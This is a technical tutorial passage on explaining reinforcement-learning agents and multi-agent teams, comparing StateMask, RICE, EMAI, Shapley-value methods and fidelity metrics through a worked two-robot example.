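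The random action must differ from the one the agent chose. In the two-robot task, replacing A's press at step 2 therefore always makes it wait, so the loss is 10 rather than 5. The rule matters less when there are more actions. In Pong, which has six, it raises the loss from one replacement by a fifth. The rule doesn't change the ranking of steps if every state offers the same number of actions, but it could in a card game where the number of legal moves varies.

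The main objective is to make the masked agent's expected return, η(masked), match the original agent's:

minimise |η(masked) − η(original)|

The absolute value matters for agents that make mistakes. Suppose A is faulty and always waits at step 2, so the team always gets 0. Replacing the wait with a press would raise the return to 10. The absolute change is 10, so the mask network should keep the wait and correctly mark step 2, where the team fails, as critical.

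An obvious way to train the network would be to raise the masked return whenever it is too low and lower it whenever it is too high. But this can overshoot each time and never settle. StateMask instead requires each update to satisfy

η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original) − η(old mask)

If the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent currently earns 7, the new masked return has to be between 7 and 13, so that it is at least as close to 10 as before. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the two returns never grows if the updates meet certain conditions, which the practical algorithm only approximates. The gap shrank steadily during training in all ten of their tasks.

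There is also a trivial solution, which is never to mask anything. To rule this out, they add a sparsity constraint that requires the network to mask at least some minimum share of steps. In practice, this becomes a bonus for masking, with a weight w. Training then works as follows:

1. Run the original agent for 500 episodes and average the returns to estimate η(original).
2. Run the agent with the current mask, and record each state, mask decision and reward.
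3. Estimate how much better or worse each mask decision was than the mask network's average from that state.
4. Use PPO to make the better decisions more likely, with the bonus for masking. Limit the size of the update.
5. Re-estimate the masked return. If it is going over the upper limit, increase a penalty, which eventually reverses the direction of the updates. Return to step 2.

Cheng and colleagues set w to 0 in five of the ten tasks, including CartPole and StarCraft II. Nothing in the objective then penalizes a network that never masks, so how much it masks presumably depends on where training starts and when it stops. They found that w made little difference to fidelity in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, but StateMask users should still check what share of steps the trained network masks.

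In MAGIC-MASK, Maliha and Hougen use a different constraint that pulls the network's average output towards its threshold of 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 at every step satisfies this constraint perfectly, so the other terms in the loss have to make it distinguish between steps.

### What StateMask found in ten tasks

The ten tasks range from CartPole and Tic-Tac-Toe to StarCraft II and DouDizhu, a Chinese card game for three players. Training took 800 steps for CartPole and 80 million for StarCraft II. Masking changed the agent's average return by between 0.00% (CartPole) and 14.98% (DouDizhu), with a mean of 5.17% across the tasks. The agent's discounted return in DouDizhu was only 0.40, so the absolute change there was about 0.06.

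A small change is impressive only if the network replaced many actions, because a mask that replaces none causes a change of 0%. Cheng and colleagues plot the share of masked steps only for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, two of the ten tasks, so the average change of 5.17% is hard to judge.

The ranking of steps is better evidence. StateMask had higher fidelity than EDGE, Value-max and the lazy gap in all ten games, whether the test used the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps. Its lead over EDGE was large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. But StateMask has an advantage in this test because its training also randomises the agent's actions.

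Individual explanations show why interventions can be more informative than predictions. In one StarCraft II game, the agent won by building an early army. StateMask marked the opening steps as critical, when the agent was producing workers and buildings. It marked the last steps as unimportant, because the enemy army was gone by then and the agent's units would have attacked the remaining buildings even without orders. A model that predicts the result from recorded episodes could easily have picked out those last steps. In Kick-And-Defend, StateMask marked the kick as critical, but not the steps when the ball was already flying towards the goal.

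Once trained, the mask network can score every step of a new episode without further simulation. This is its main advantage over the method of overriding one step at a time, which needs new simulations for each episode.

### RICE's simpler objective

Much of StateMask's complexity comes from the absolute value in its objective. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes it by assuming that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking then can't raise the return, so keeping the masked return close to the original means making it as high as possible.

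The proof starts from the fact that the difference between the masked and the original return is a weighted sum over the states that the masked agent visits. A state contributes 0 if the agent keeps its own action there, because a policy's average advantage over itself is 0. If a random action replaces the agent's, the state contributes the random action's average advantage, which is assumed to be 0 or negative, so the whole sum is 0 or negative.

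RICE trains the mask network with ordinary PPO on the reward

R′ = R + αm

where m is 1 if the network masks the step and 0 otherwise. The bonus α prevents the trivial solution of never masking.

Suppose a coin flip replaces A's action at each masked step. Masking step 2 then lowers the reward by 5 on average and adds a bonus of α. If α is below 5, the network should keep A's action at step 2 and mask the other two steps. If α is above 5, it should mask all three, and the explanation would be that none of A's actions mattered. If the replacement must differ from the agent's action, as in StateMask, masking step 2 lowers the reward by 10, so the threshold for α is 10.

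In effect, α sets how large a loss has to be before a step counts as critical, so it should depend on the size of the rewards. But RICE used the same default for a simulated robot with a return of about 3,600 and a cryptocurrency miner with a return of about 14. The paper gives that default as 0.01 in one place and 0.0001 in another. It tested values of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and fidelity changed little.

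Across eight tasks, RICE's fidelity was comparable to StateMask's, and training took 16.8% less time on average. Training time fell from 30.5 hours to 24.7 for the driving task and from 26 minutes to 22 for a simulated running robot. RICE is faster because it doesn't have to keep estimating the masked and original returns. The speedup is fairly modest, and the simpler code may be the better reason to use RICE.

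This assumption can fail because an agent that is far better than random overall can still be worse than random in a few states. RICE defends the assumption on the grounds that a trained agent should do much better than an untrained one. But for the faulty robot that always waits at step 2, a coin flip at that step raises the average return from 0 to 5. RICE's network would therefore mask the step, earning the bonus as well, and would report the one step where the team fails as unimportant.

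Cheng and colleagues had already found this problem when they developed StateMask. They tested StateMask on poorly trained agents in four games and compared it with a version that directly maximises the masked return, as RICE does. The table shows how much each kind of mask changed the agent's return.

| Game | StateMask | Direct maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 5.34% | 7.53% |
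| Connect 4 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | 12.89% | 28.57% |

Direct maximisation also had lower fidelity. It tended to improve the agent by replacing its mistakes, which hid the steps that explained its defeats. This matters for RICE, which looks for good places to restart the training of agents that have stopped improving, because such agents probably still make some mistakes. RICE's version is probably fine for a well-trained agent, but StateMask's objective is safer for explaining a failure. The questioner can also test the assumption by overriding the agent in a sample of states and checking whether the return ever rises.

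### When either of two steps would be enough

In a variant of the two-robot task, the switch works if A presses it at step 1 or step 2. A still presses it at both steps. The table shows the average loss from replacing A's actions.

| A's actions replaced | Loss with a coin flip | Loss if the action must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 only | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 10 |

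Overriding one step at a time has the same problem as hiding one of two lamps at a time. It would suggest that neither press matters, although the team earns nothing if both are missing. McNamee and Chockler acknowledge that their method doesn't account for such combinations. Fault localisation does slightly better because it sometimes replaces both actions in the same episode. If it replaces each action with a coin flip 20% of the time, the team would fail in 5% of the episodes where the press at step 1 is replaced and in none of the others. Detecting that difference takes many episodes.

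A mask network also replaces several actions in one episode, so it would learn not to replace both presses, but it could keep either one. Keeping only the first press gives the same return and the same number of masked steps as keeping only the second, so StateMask's rule doesn't favor either, and the choice depends on chance events in training. The explanation would then label one press critical and the other unimportant.

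If the network keeps only the second press, it also gets little training on the state it has to score. In the original episode, A has already pressed the switch by step 2, but in the masked episodes it never has. The network's score for that state may therefore be meaningless. Training several mask networks from different random starting points would show whether they mark the same steps as critical.

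Shapley values give the two presses equal credit. If the replacement must differ from A's action, whichever press joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. A 200-step episode has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of actions to replace, which is too many to evaluate, so *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* estimates the values from a sample of altered episodes. It also estimates what would have happened in the particular episode that occurred, rather than in an average one. It uses the credits to train agents, but the same calculation could in principle explain an agent with a fixed policy.

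*Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) looks for groups of states that matter together. The method collects episodes that succeeded even though the agent took the default action in most states, which shows that its few remaining decisions were enough. It also collects episodes that failed even though the agent took the default action in only a few states, which shows that its own decisions in those states were needed. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then finds states that tend to appear together in these sets, and the algorithm ranks the groups by how well the agent does when it chooses its own actions only in that group's states.

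The results were mixed. In the Atari game Krull, one version of the method needed fewer of the agent's actions to recover its performance than any alternative, including the ranking of single states. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull has states that matter little individually but a lot together. Judged by the share of states kept, all three versions beat the single-state ranking in Bowling, but keeping the most frequently visited states did even better. In many other games, the groups beat only one of these two alternatives. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods, which is sensible because the best one varied so much.

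### When a good step and a bad step cancel out

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss helpful and harmful steps in the same episode if their effects offset each other. Suppose the original two-robot task has a fourth step, at which A always presses a second switch, which reduces the team's return by 10. This cancels the 10 the team earns for opening the door, so its return is 0.

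| A's actions replaced | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Step 2 only | −10 |
| Step 4 only | 10 |
| Steps 2 and 4 | 0 |

The replacements here follow StateMask's rule. Masking both steps leaves the return at 0, so it satisfies the objective perfectly and also earns the sparsity bonus. StateMask could therefore mark A's most useful action and its worst mistake as equally unimportant. RICE's network would mask the mistake at step 4 and, if α is small enough, keep the useful press at step 2.

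Overriding one step at a time works well here, because it gives a loss of 10 for step 2 and a gain of 10 for step 4. It fails when either of two steps is enough on its own, whereas a mask network can at least show that one of them has to stay. So it makes sense to use a mask network to narrow a long episode down to a few candidate steps, and then override those individually and in pairs. The test should also include some steps that the network masked, since steps that cancel each other out would be among them.

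Effects can also cancel out across episodes. If an unusual move wins half the games the agent would have lost and loses half the games it would have won, the average return may not change. Comparing results game by game, from the same starting state and random seed, would reveal this.

### Working without a simulator

These methods depend on a simulator, because it would be dangerous to let an agent drive a real car at random in traffic to see which decisions were critical. RICE points out that developers usually train such agents in a simulator and can use the same one to explain them. An outside auditor may not have that simulator, and Cheng and colleagues suggest in StateMask that building one could be future work.

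A substitute simulator can mislead the auditor if its other drivers are more forgiving than real ones. A late lane change will then look harmless because the other cars always make room, and the explanation will be wrong for real roads. Before relying on the simulator, the auditor could run the agent in it without overrides and check that crashes and near misses happen about as often as they do in recordings of real driving.

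## Find which agent in a team mattered

A mask network shows when a single agent's actions matter. Chen and colleagues used StateMask to rank the members of a team, as a baseline for their own method, EMAI. They trained a separate mask network for each agent, treating its teammates as part of the environment, and compared the scores at a given step. StateMask performed poorly, which they attribute to the fact that it compares the time steps of one agent, not different agents at the same step.

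### Why separate masks don't rank agents

StateMask's score for an agent is the probability that the agent's network keeps the agent's action. Suppose that at some step a random action by one agent lowers the team's reward by 2, a random action by another lowers it by 50, and the bonus for masking is 1. Both networks do best by keeping their agent's action, so training pushes both scores towards 1. Any remaining difference between the scores depends more on how training went than on how much each random action lowers the reward.

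Separate masks also miss how teammates cover for each other, because each network learns while the rest of the team acts normally. If either of two agents can do a job, masking one of them doesn't hurt the team's performance, so both networks mask their agent and both agents look unimportant.

Leave-one-out is a simple way to put agents on a common scale. It randomises each agent in turn throughout a batch of episodes, as in the two-robot table, and ranks them by how far the average return falls. With 27 agents, it needs 14,000 episodes if each agent gets 500 and another 500 are run normally. But it gives only one number per agent for the whole episode. Doing the same at every step of a 200-step episode, with 100 continuations each time, would take 540,000 continuations. Leave-one-out has the same problem with agents that cover for each other.

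### How EMAI trains the masks together

EMAI has one masking agent for each team member and trains them as a team of their own:

1. Each target agent chooses an action using its fixed policy.
2. Each masking agent receives its target agent's observation and either keeps the action or replaces it with a random one.
3. The environment carries out the resulting joint action and returns the team's reward. The masking agents also get a bonus β for each action they replaced.
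4. A shared critic combines the masking agents' values into one estimate for the team, and training updates the critic and the masking agents together.

In EMAI, a team member is more important at a given step if its masking agent is less likely to replace its action. Each masking agent decides from its own observation, so EMAI doesn't have to search every combination of masks.

In the two-robot task, A and B take six actions between them, and only A's press at step 2 and B's walk at step 3 matter. The masking agents should always replace the other four. The table shows what they earn on average, depending on what they do with the two that matter.

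| Important actions replaced | Average return | Return plus bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 + 4β |
| One of them | 5 | 5 + 5β |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 + 6β |

If β is below 3.75, keeping both actions earns the most, and EMAI should correctly report that A mattered at step 2 and B at step 3. If β is above 3.75, masking both earns the most, and neither robot appears to matter.

Between 2.5 and 3.75, training could also get stuck. If both masking agents already replace the important actions, neither gains by being the only one to stop, because A's press adds only 2.5 when B acts at random. The critic doesn't solve this, because its weights are non-negative, as in QMIX, so each masking agent's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

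Training the masks together also doesn't make the masking probability measure how much reward is lost when an agent acts randomly. Two agents whose random actions would reduce reward by 2 and 50 could still both have a masking probability near 0. EMAI should be good at separating agents whose random actions reduce reward by more than the bonus from those whose random actions reduce it by less, but the order within each group is less reliable.

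EMAI may also mask a harmful agent and report it as unimportant, as RICE does. Its stated objective, like StateMask's, is to keep the masked return close to the original in either direction. But its masking agents learn by Q-learning, which favours whichever choice leads to more reward. An extra term in the loss pulls the critic's estimate towards the original return, but may not be enough to prevent the error. Chen and colleagues developed EMAI for well-trained teams and did not test it on poorly trained ones.

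### EMAI's results in seven tasks

The seven tasks were three StarCraft II battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks in which agents move to landmarks. At every step, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of the agent that each method ranked highest. They compared the change in the episode's reward with the change from randomising an agent picked at random. EMAI had the highest fidelity on this test in all seven tasks, exceeding the baselines by 11% to 118%.

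Two of the baselines had white-box access to the agents' internals. One ranked agents by the individual values that QMIX or a similar algorithm had learned. The other used gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of an agent's action is to the agent's inputs.

EMAI outperformed both without this access, but both were weak baselines. QMIX's individual values have no common scale, so comparing them between agents makes little sense, and a sensitive action isn't necessarily one the team depends on. Leave-one-out and Shapley values would have been more natural comparisons, but Chen and colleagues tested neither.

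The largest task was a battle between 27 agents and 30 enemies of the same type, where the baselines did about as well as picking agents at random, or worse. EMAI picked out the agents on the flanks, who spread out early to half-surround the enemy. Chen and colleagues consider this formation the key to winning, and the formation would be hard to spot by watching who hits whom. In a football counter-attack, EMAI highlighted the player carrying the ball, then the player running to receive the pass, and finally the one who scored.

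The fidelity test favours EMAI somewhat, because EMAI also learns from random actions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the top-ranked agent. In the 27-agent battle, this lowered the reward by 1.41 when EMAI ranked the agents and by 0.35 to 0.48 when a baseline did. EMAI's rankings led to the largest average drop in all seven tasks, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend entirely on random actions.

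### Shapley values for a team

An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins a coalition, or group of team members, over every order in which the members could join. Agents outside the coalition follow a baseline, such as acting at random. In the two-robot task, A and B each get 3.75, compared with 5 each under leave-one-out. The two Shapley values add up to 7.5, the loss when both robots act at random.

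With about 134 million coalitions for 27 agents, exact values would take far too many episodes. The table compares the cost of several approaches.

| Approach for 27 agents | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 500 episodes per agent plus 500 normal ones | 14,000 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random joining orders | 28,000 |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random coalitions per agent | 54,000 |
| Exact coalitions, 500 episodes each | 67 billion |

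Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used the random-coalition approach in *Collective eXplainable AI*. For each agent, they repeatedly drew a random coalition of the others, ran one episode with the agent and one without it, and averaged the differences. With 1,000 coalitions per agent and a team of five, this took about 10 hours on a desktop processor. An alternative is to draw joining orders, where every agent starts out following the baseline and the agents switch to their own policies one at a time. This takes less computation because one order gives a contribution for every agent.

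The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to every coalition size, so the sampler should first pick a size uniformly at random and then pick a random coalition of that size. If it instead flips a coin for each of 26 teammates, most coalitions will have about 13 members, and the result will no longer estimate the Shapley value.

The estimates were close to the exact values where Heuillet and colleagues could compute both. For three predators chasing a prey, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the difference was 8% for the faster two and 53% for the slowest. The 53% was large only because the slowest predator's value was close to zero.

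Heuillet and colleagues got their most useful result from a game called Harvest, in which six agents gather apples and have to avoid stripping the trees bare. One agent had a Shapley value near zero, and watching it showed that it wandered without picking any apples. When the researchers removed it from the game, the team's total reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values hardly changed, so the Shapley value had correctly predicted the effect of removing it.

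*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that leave-one-out is often enough. In teams of at most six language-model agents, it was as good as methods that test many coalitions at identifying the agents the team most depended on, and its cost was 2.2 to 11.9 times lower. The result may not hold for a team of 27 with many interchangeable agents.

### Immediate rewards are cheaper but can mislead

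In *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) reduce the computation much further by looking only one step ahead. At each step, they copy the environment once for each agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing while the others act normally, and they record how much the team's immediate reward changes. Averaging these changes over many steps gives each agent's importance. For 27 agents, this takes only 27 extra simulated steps per time step.

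They report a strong correlation with exact Shapley values in two tasks, one where agents collect food together and one where robots deliver shelves in a warehouse. But the measure misses delayed effects. In the two-robot task, A's press at step 2 earns nothing until B walks at step 3. If A does nothing at step 2, the immediate reward is still 0, so A's importance is 0 and B gets all the credit. The shortcut is therefore best suited to tasks where the reward immediately follows the actions that earned it.

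### What replaces the missing agent

All of these methods need a stand-in for the missing agent, and the choice of stand-in changes the result. If the stand-in for A or B waits instead of acting at random, the team earns nothing unless both robots follow their own policies. The loss from replacing either robot then rises from 5 to 10, and the Shapley value of each rises from 3.75 to 5.

Heuillet and colleagues compared three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, the values from doing nothing and from copying a teammate differed by 73 reward units on average, a large gap for a team that earns about 450. The values from copying and from acting at random differed by only about 20. Replaced agents that copied or acted at random kept moving and could destroy trees, so the results partly reflected that damage. Heuillet and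 colleagues therefore recommend doing nothing as the substitute.

That seems right for Harvest, but doing nothing isn't always neutral. A goalkeeper who stands still in the middle of the goal may block shots, and a car that stops on a motorway is dangerous. Some tasks have no "do nothing" action. It makes sense to choose a substitute that matches the failure of interest, such as a robot losing power or malfunctioning, and to check whether a different substitute changes the ranking.

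### Which agent mattered at a particular moment

Heuillet and colleagues concluded that Shapley values can't explain a single episode, because episodes differ by chance and the method has to average over many of them. In *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues address this with a simulator that can be reset. They return to the state of interest, draw a random coalition, and run the episode to the end once with the agent being assessed and once without it. Both runs use the same random seed to reduce noise.

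This gives each agent a value at each step, which was also the goal of EMAI. Ruggeri and colleagues' values are in units of return, so they are easier to compare between agents than masking probabilities. But every new episode needs new simulations, whereas EMAI's masking agents, once trained, can score one immediately.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their estimates in a predator-prey game without randomness, where they could compute exact values from all eight coalitions of three predators. Their estimates were consistently closer to the exact values than the values that the algorithm from *Shapley Q-value* learned during training, which were barely better than random numbers. This is good evidence against using training-time credit as an explanation, although it comes from one small game.

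In one episode, the values showed that one predator had almost no effect on the chase from step 5 on, which was not obvious from its path. Just before the catch, the values of the other two also dropped sharply. Both were so close to the prey that if either had stopped, the other would probably have caught it.

In another test, three antennas adjusted their angles to give phone users a good signal. One antenna had the highest share of well-served users, but another had the highest Shapley value because it covered a larger area. An antenna's own performance was therefore a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

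### When two agents can do the same job

Suppose we add a spare robot, C, to the two-robot task. C can also press the switch at step 2, and does so whenever A does. The team earns 10 if at least one of A and C presses the switch and B walks. The table shows what happens when we randomise A and C but not B.

| Robots acting at random | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
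| C only | 10 | 0 |
| A and C | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Leave-one-out gives robots A and C 0 each, because the team can do without either one as long as it keeps the other. Shapley values give them 1.25 each, since whichever joins first adds 2.5 and the other adds nothing.

EMAI's answer depends on β. Consider only the two presses at step 2:

- Keeping both earns 10.
- Masking one earns 10 + β.
- Masking both earns 7.5 + 2β.

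If β is below 2.5, the masking agents do best to mask one robot and keep the other. They could then mark A as important and C as unimportant, or the reverse, even though the robots are identical. If β is above 2.5, they should mask both, and neither robot appears to matter.

This also creates a problem for the fidelity test. Suppose EMAI keeps A and masks C. A's press matters only because C acts at random, but the test randomises A while C acts normally, so the return doesn't change. A low fidelity score could therefore mean that the agents are redundant rather than that EMAI found nothing important.

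A Shapley value also depends on who else is on the team. Without C, the spare robot, A and B had 3.75 each. With C on the team, and B also able to join or leave the coalition, A and C get 0.83 each and B gets 4.58. A behaves as before, but it matters less because C can replace it. A small Shapley value could therefore belong to a weak agent or to a strong one with a good backup.

To tell these apart, we can randomise agents in pairs. A team of 27 has 351 pairs, which would take 175,500 episodes at 500 per pair. If that is too many, we can start with pairs of agents that have the same role or stand close together. Randomising pairs still misses jobs that any of three agents could do, so we should also randomise some larger groups.

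### MACIE and measures of teamwork

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with measures of how well agents work together. It fits a causal model to the team's recorded states, actions and rewards, and uses the model to predict what would have happened if an agent had followed a baseline policy. It then estimates the Shapley values by sampling coalitions of agents, and uses templates to turn the numbers into sentences.

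In principle, this could help someone who has recordings but no simulator. But like other models fitted to recordings, it can't estimate the effect of an action that never varied in them. MACIE's default model explained 71% of the variation on average in Weinberg's tests, so its predictions could also be wrong when the data do vary.

The measures of teamwork need particular care. For two agents, Weinberg takes the loss from replacing both and subtracts the two separate losses. A positive score is supposed to mean cooperation, and a negative one interference or redundancy. The examples above give the opposite:

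| Pair | Loss from replacing both | Separate losses | Score | MACIE's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, who need each other | 7.5 | 5 and 5 | −2.5 | Interference or redundancy |
| A and C, who can replace each other | 2.5 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 | Cooperation |

When two agents depend on each other, removing either one does much of the damage, so the damage from removing each separately adds up to more than the damage from removing both. When they can replace each other, the damage appears only when both are removed. Anyone using this score should reverse its sign.

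The experiments are also too small to show that MACIE works for realistic teams. They cover 90 episodes with two or three agents, which followed simple greedy rules instead of extensively trained policies. Seven of the ten agents got negative scores, so a random policy would have done better. Weinberg sampled 12 to 15 coalitions to save time, but a team of two or three agents has only 4 or 8, so computing the exact values would have taken fewer evaluations. Weinberg acknowledges that MACIE still needs testing on well-trained agents and larger teams.

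### Measuring influence without a reward

All of these methods require the auditor to know the reward. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that needs only the agents' action probabilities and a record of the states. The method measures how each agent's actions change what its teammates are likely to do.

Agents usually move at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The method therefore takes the recorded states before and after a time step and applies the agents' moves one by one in a random order. Before and after each move, it queries the policies of the teammates whose moves are still to come. The agent gets credit for the change in their certainty, which is

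certainty = log(number of actions) − entropy

For example, a teammate that gives four actions a probability of 25% each has a certainty of 0 bits. If an agent's move changes this to 85% for one action and 5% for each of the others, the teammate's certainty rises to 1.15 bits, and the agent gets credit for the increase. The final score averages these changes over the episode. A second version measures agreement instead, by swapping two agents' positions and checking whether each would act as the other does.

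The idea is that a helpful action often makes a teammate's next move obvious. For example, when an agent steps on a key that unlocks a path, its teammate becomes more likely to take that path. In a food-collecting game where all the agents must gather around the same apple, one agent moved next to an apple, which made its teammates more certain about where to go. The move also raised the team's value estimates, which the method doesn't use.

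But certainty isn't always good. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain when predators approached, presumably because it had to flee, while its expected return fell. The predators did better when they kept several options available. In simulated football, changes in certainty only partly matched changes in value. Interpreting the score therefore requires some knowledge of the task, and the score can't reliably distinguish helping a teammate from leaving it with no choice.

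It can also miss an agent on which the whole result depends. B walks regardless of what A does, so A's press doesn't change B's action probabilities and A gets no credit for it. The method is best understood as a measure of who influences whom. It works best when the policies are stochastic and each agent can observe the whole state, since an agent can't react to something it doesn't observe.

### Summaries of what a team does

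Sometimes people want to know how a team divides its work rather than how its agents rank. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises an episode as a diagram of tasks. Labels show which agents completed each task, and arrows show which tasks came before others. The method is for decentralised teams, in which each agent acts on its own observations without a shared clock. It takes the order of tasks from each agent's record and joins the records wherever agents completed the same task.

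The diagrams are much smaller than a separate graph for each agent. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagram for one episode had 8 nodes and about 8 arrows on average. The separate graphs, which covered 100 episodes, had 534 nodes and 525 arrows in total. In a study, 20 people answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs.

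Boggess and colleagues also use the diagrams to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. If the order of two tasks is unclear, the answer is that one "may" need to come first. In a second study, with 21 people, these answers helped participants predict the team's behaviour better than answers that left out the uncertainty. But in a warehouse task with four robots and 19 tasks, every condition in the answers to "when" questions was uncertain, which probably makes those answers much less useful.

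These summaries show who does what, with whom and in what order, but not which agents mattered. In the two-robot task, A and B share no tasks, so the diagram would show the press and the walk without an arrow between them, even though the team earns nothing unless A presses. If the spare robot C also presses, the diagram would label the press with both A and C, whether the switch needed both robots or only one.

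*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a team's joint actions over time instead of its tasks. It learns common patterns from recorded episodes, divides them into time intervals and lists the main actions in each one. To check that the summary is accurate, Wai and colleagues had agents follow it as a strategy. The agents won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the original policy, which is strong evidence that the summary captured what the team needed to do in that task.

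MEASE still doesn't show which agents the team could have done without. It also drops any action that fewer than a chosen number of agents perform in the same interval. If that number is two, the summary would omit a decisive action by a single agent, such as A's press.

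## Test whether the explanation is true of the agent

All of these methods produce a ranking of features, steps or agents, but the ranking may be wrong. Researchers usually check it by disturbing whatever the explanation marks as important and measuring how much the result changes. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe the general rule: if two explanations pick the same number of pixels or steps, the one whose picks change the result more when disturbed has the higher fidelity. Papers differ in how they turn this rule into a score.

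### Scoring a ranking of steps

The test that Guo and colleagues designed for EDGE works on one recorded episode at a time:

1. Take the K steps that the explanation ranks highest, and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Make the agent act at random until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the episode normally, and compare the final reward with the original one.

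If the run covers l of the episode's T steps and the reward changes by d, the score is

fidelity score = log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where d_max is the largest change possible in that game. Lower is better, because randomising a few truly decisive steps should change the reward a lot. If the run covers a tenth of the episode and the reward changes by half the maximum, the score is ln 0.2 = −1.61. If it takes four tenths of the episode to cause the same change, the score is ln 0.8 = −0.22.

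Cheng and colleagues use the same test for StateMask but reverse the sign, so these two results become 1.61 and 0.22, and higher is better. The scores are easy to misread when moving between the two papers, so it helps to check the direction first.

The score also favours short runs, sometimes wrongly. In the two-robot task, suppose both robots act at random at the chosen steps. An explanation that names only step 2 covers a third of the episode and changes the return by half the maximum, which gives −0.41. The complete answer, steps 2 and 3, covers two thirds and changes the return by three quarters of the maximum, which gives a worse score of −0.12. Scores are therefore only comparable between runs of the same length. Using the same K for every method doesn't guarantee equal run lengths, because one method's top steps may be scattered while another's are adjacent.

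Chance can make a short run look even better. Suppose an agent wins 90% of the time at a game that is partly random. If we replay a win and randomise two unimportant steps out of 200, the agent will still lose about 10% of the time, so the average change is a tenth of the maximum. The score is ln 0.01 − ln 0.1 = −2.30, which is better than either result above. Replaying the same games without any random actions would show how much of the change is due to chance.

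If the reward doesn't change at all, the second logarithm is undefined. A simple fix is to average the changes over many replays before taking the logarithm. Guo and colleagues accept that the test needs to be more rigorous, and suggest using several runs of steps instead of only the longest.

### Scoring a ranking of agents

To test EMAI, Chen and colleagues use the relative reward difference (RRD), which they adapted from AIRS. It divides the change from randomising the top-ranked agent at every step by the change from randomising an agent picked at random:

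RRD = |Rₑ − Rₒ| / |Rᵣ − Rₒ|

Rₒ is the normal reward, Rₑ is the reward when the agent is picked using the explanation, and Rᵣ is the reward when the agent is picked at random. A higher RRD is better, and an RRD below 1 means the explanation did worse than chance.

In the two-robot task, a correct explanation picks A at step 2 and B at step 3. Randomising those actions lowers the average return from 10 to 2.5, a change of 7.5. If the robot is instead chosen at random at each step, A acts at random at step 2 only half the time, so A still presses with probability 0.75. B likewise walks with probability 0.75. The average return is then 5.625, a change of 4.375, so the RRD is 7.5 / 4.375 = 1.71.

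Dividing by the result of a random choice improves on EDGE's score, but an RRD above 1 is still easy to get. An explanation that names A at every step changes the return by 5 and gets an RRD of 1.14, although it is wrong about step 3. A second comparison, against a fixed ranking like this one, would help show whether a method tracks how importance shifts from step to step.

RRDs from different tasks also can't be compared. If we add 25 robots that do nothing useful, a random choice rarely picks the robot that matters, and the same correct explanation gets an RRD of about 20 instead of 1.71. The estimate also becomes unreliable, because the change from a random choice is only 0.37. With 500 episodes, the measured RRD would usually be between 14 and 37.

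### Check the parts marked unimportant too

These tests can catch an explanation that marks an unimportant step as important, but not one that misses an important step. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes a reverse test, which disturbs everything the explanation marks as unimportant and checks that little changes. StateMask uses a test of this kind when it compares the masked agent's return with the original agent's.

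The two tests can disagree. Suppose four robots, P, Q, R and S, can each press a button or wait. The team earns 10 if P and Q both press, or if R and S both press. All four always press, and a random action is equally likely to be a press or a wait.

| Robots named as important | Loss if the named robots act at random | Loss if the other robots act at random |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0 | 0 |
| P and R | 2.5 | 2.5 |

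The usual test selects for a large loss in the first column, which gives P and R. The reverse test selects for a small loss in the second column, which gives P and Q. Both answers are reasonable. Someone worried about two robots failing at once would watch pairs like P and R, while someone who can keep only two robots would keep P and Q.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that this is a general problem for explanations of prediction models. They prove that any two of three standard measures, including versions of the two tests above, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither measure has to be faulty, because "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons to make or how to combine them. The evaluator should therefore justify those choices by what the explanation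 is for.

To find missed steps, we can measure the effect of randomising a sample of steps that includes some with low scores. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define what they call true criticality for this purpose:

c(t, n) = expected return under the agent's policy − expected return with n random actions from step t

Like overriding a single step, this takes many reruns from the same point. To save time, they count rewards over only the next h steps. If the random actions affect rewards equally at every later step, this omits a fraction γʰ of the effect. With γ = 0.99, that fraction is below 1% when h = 459.

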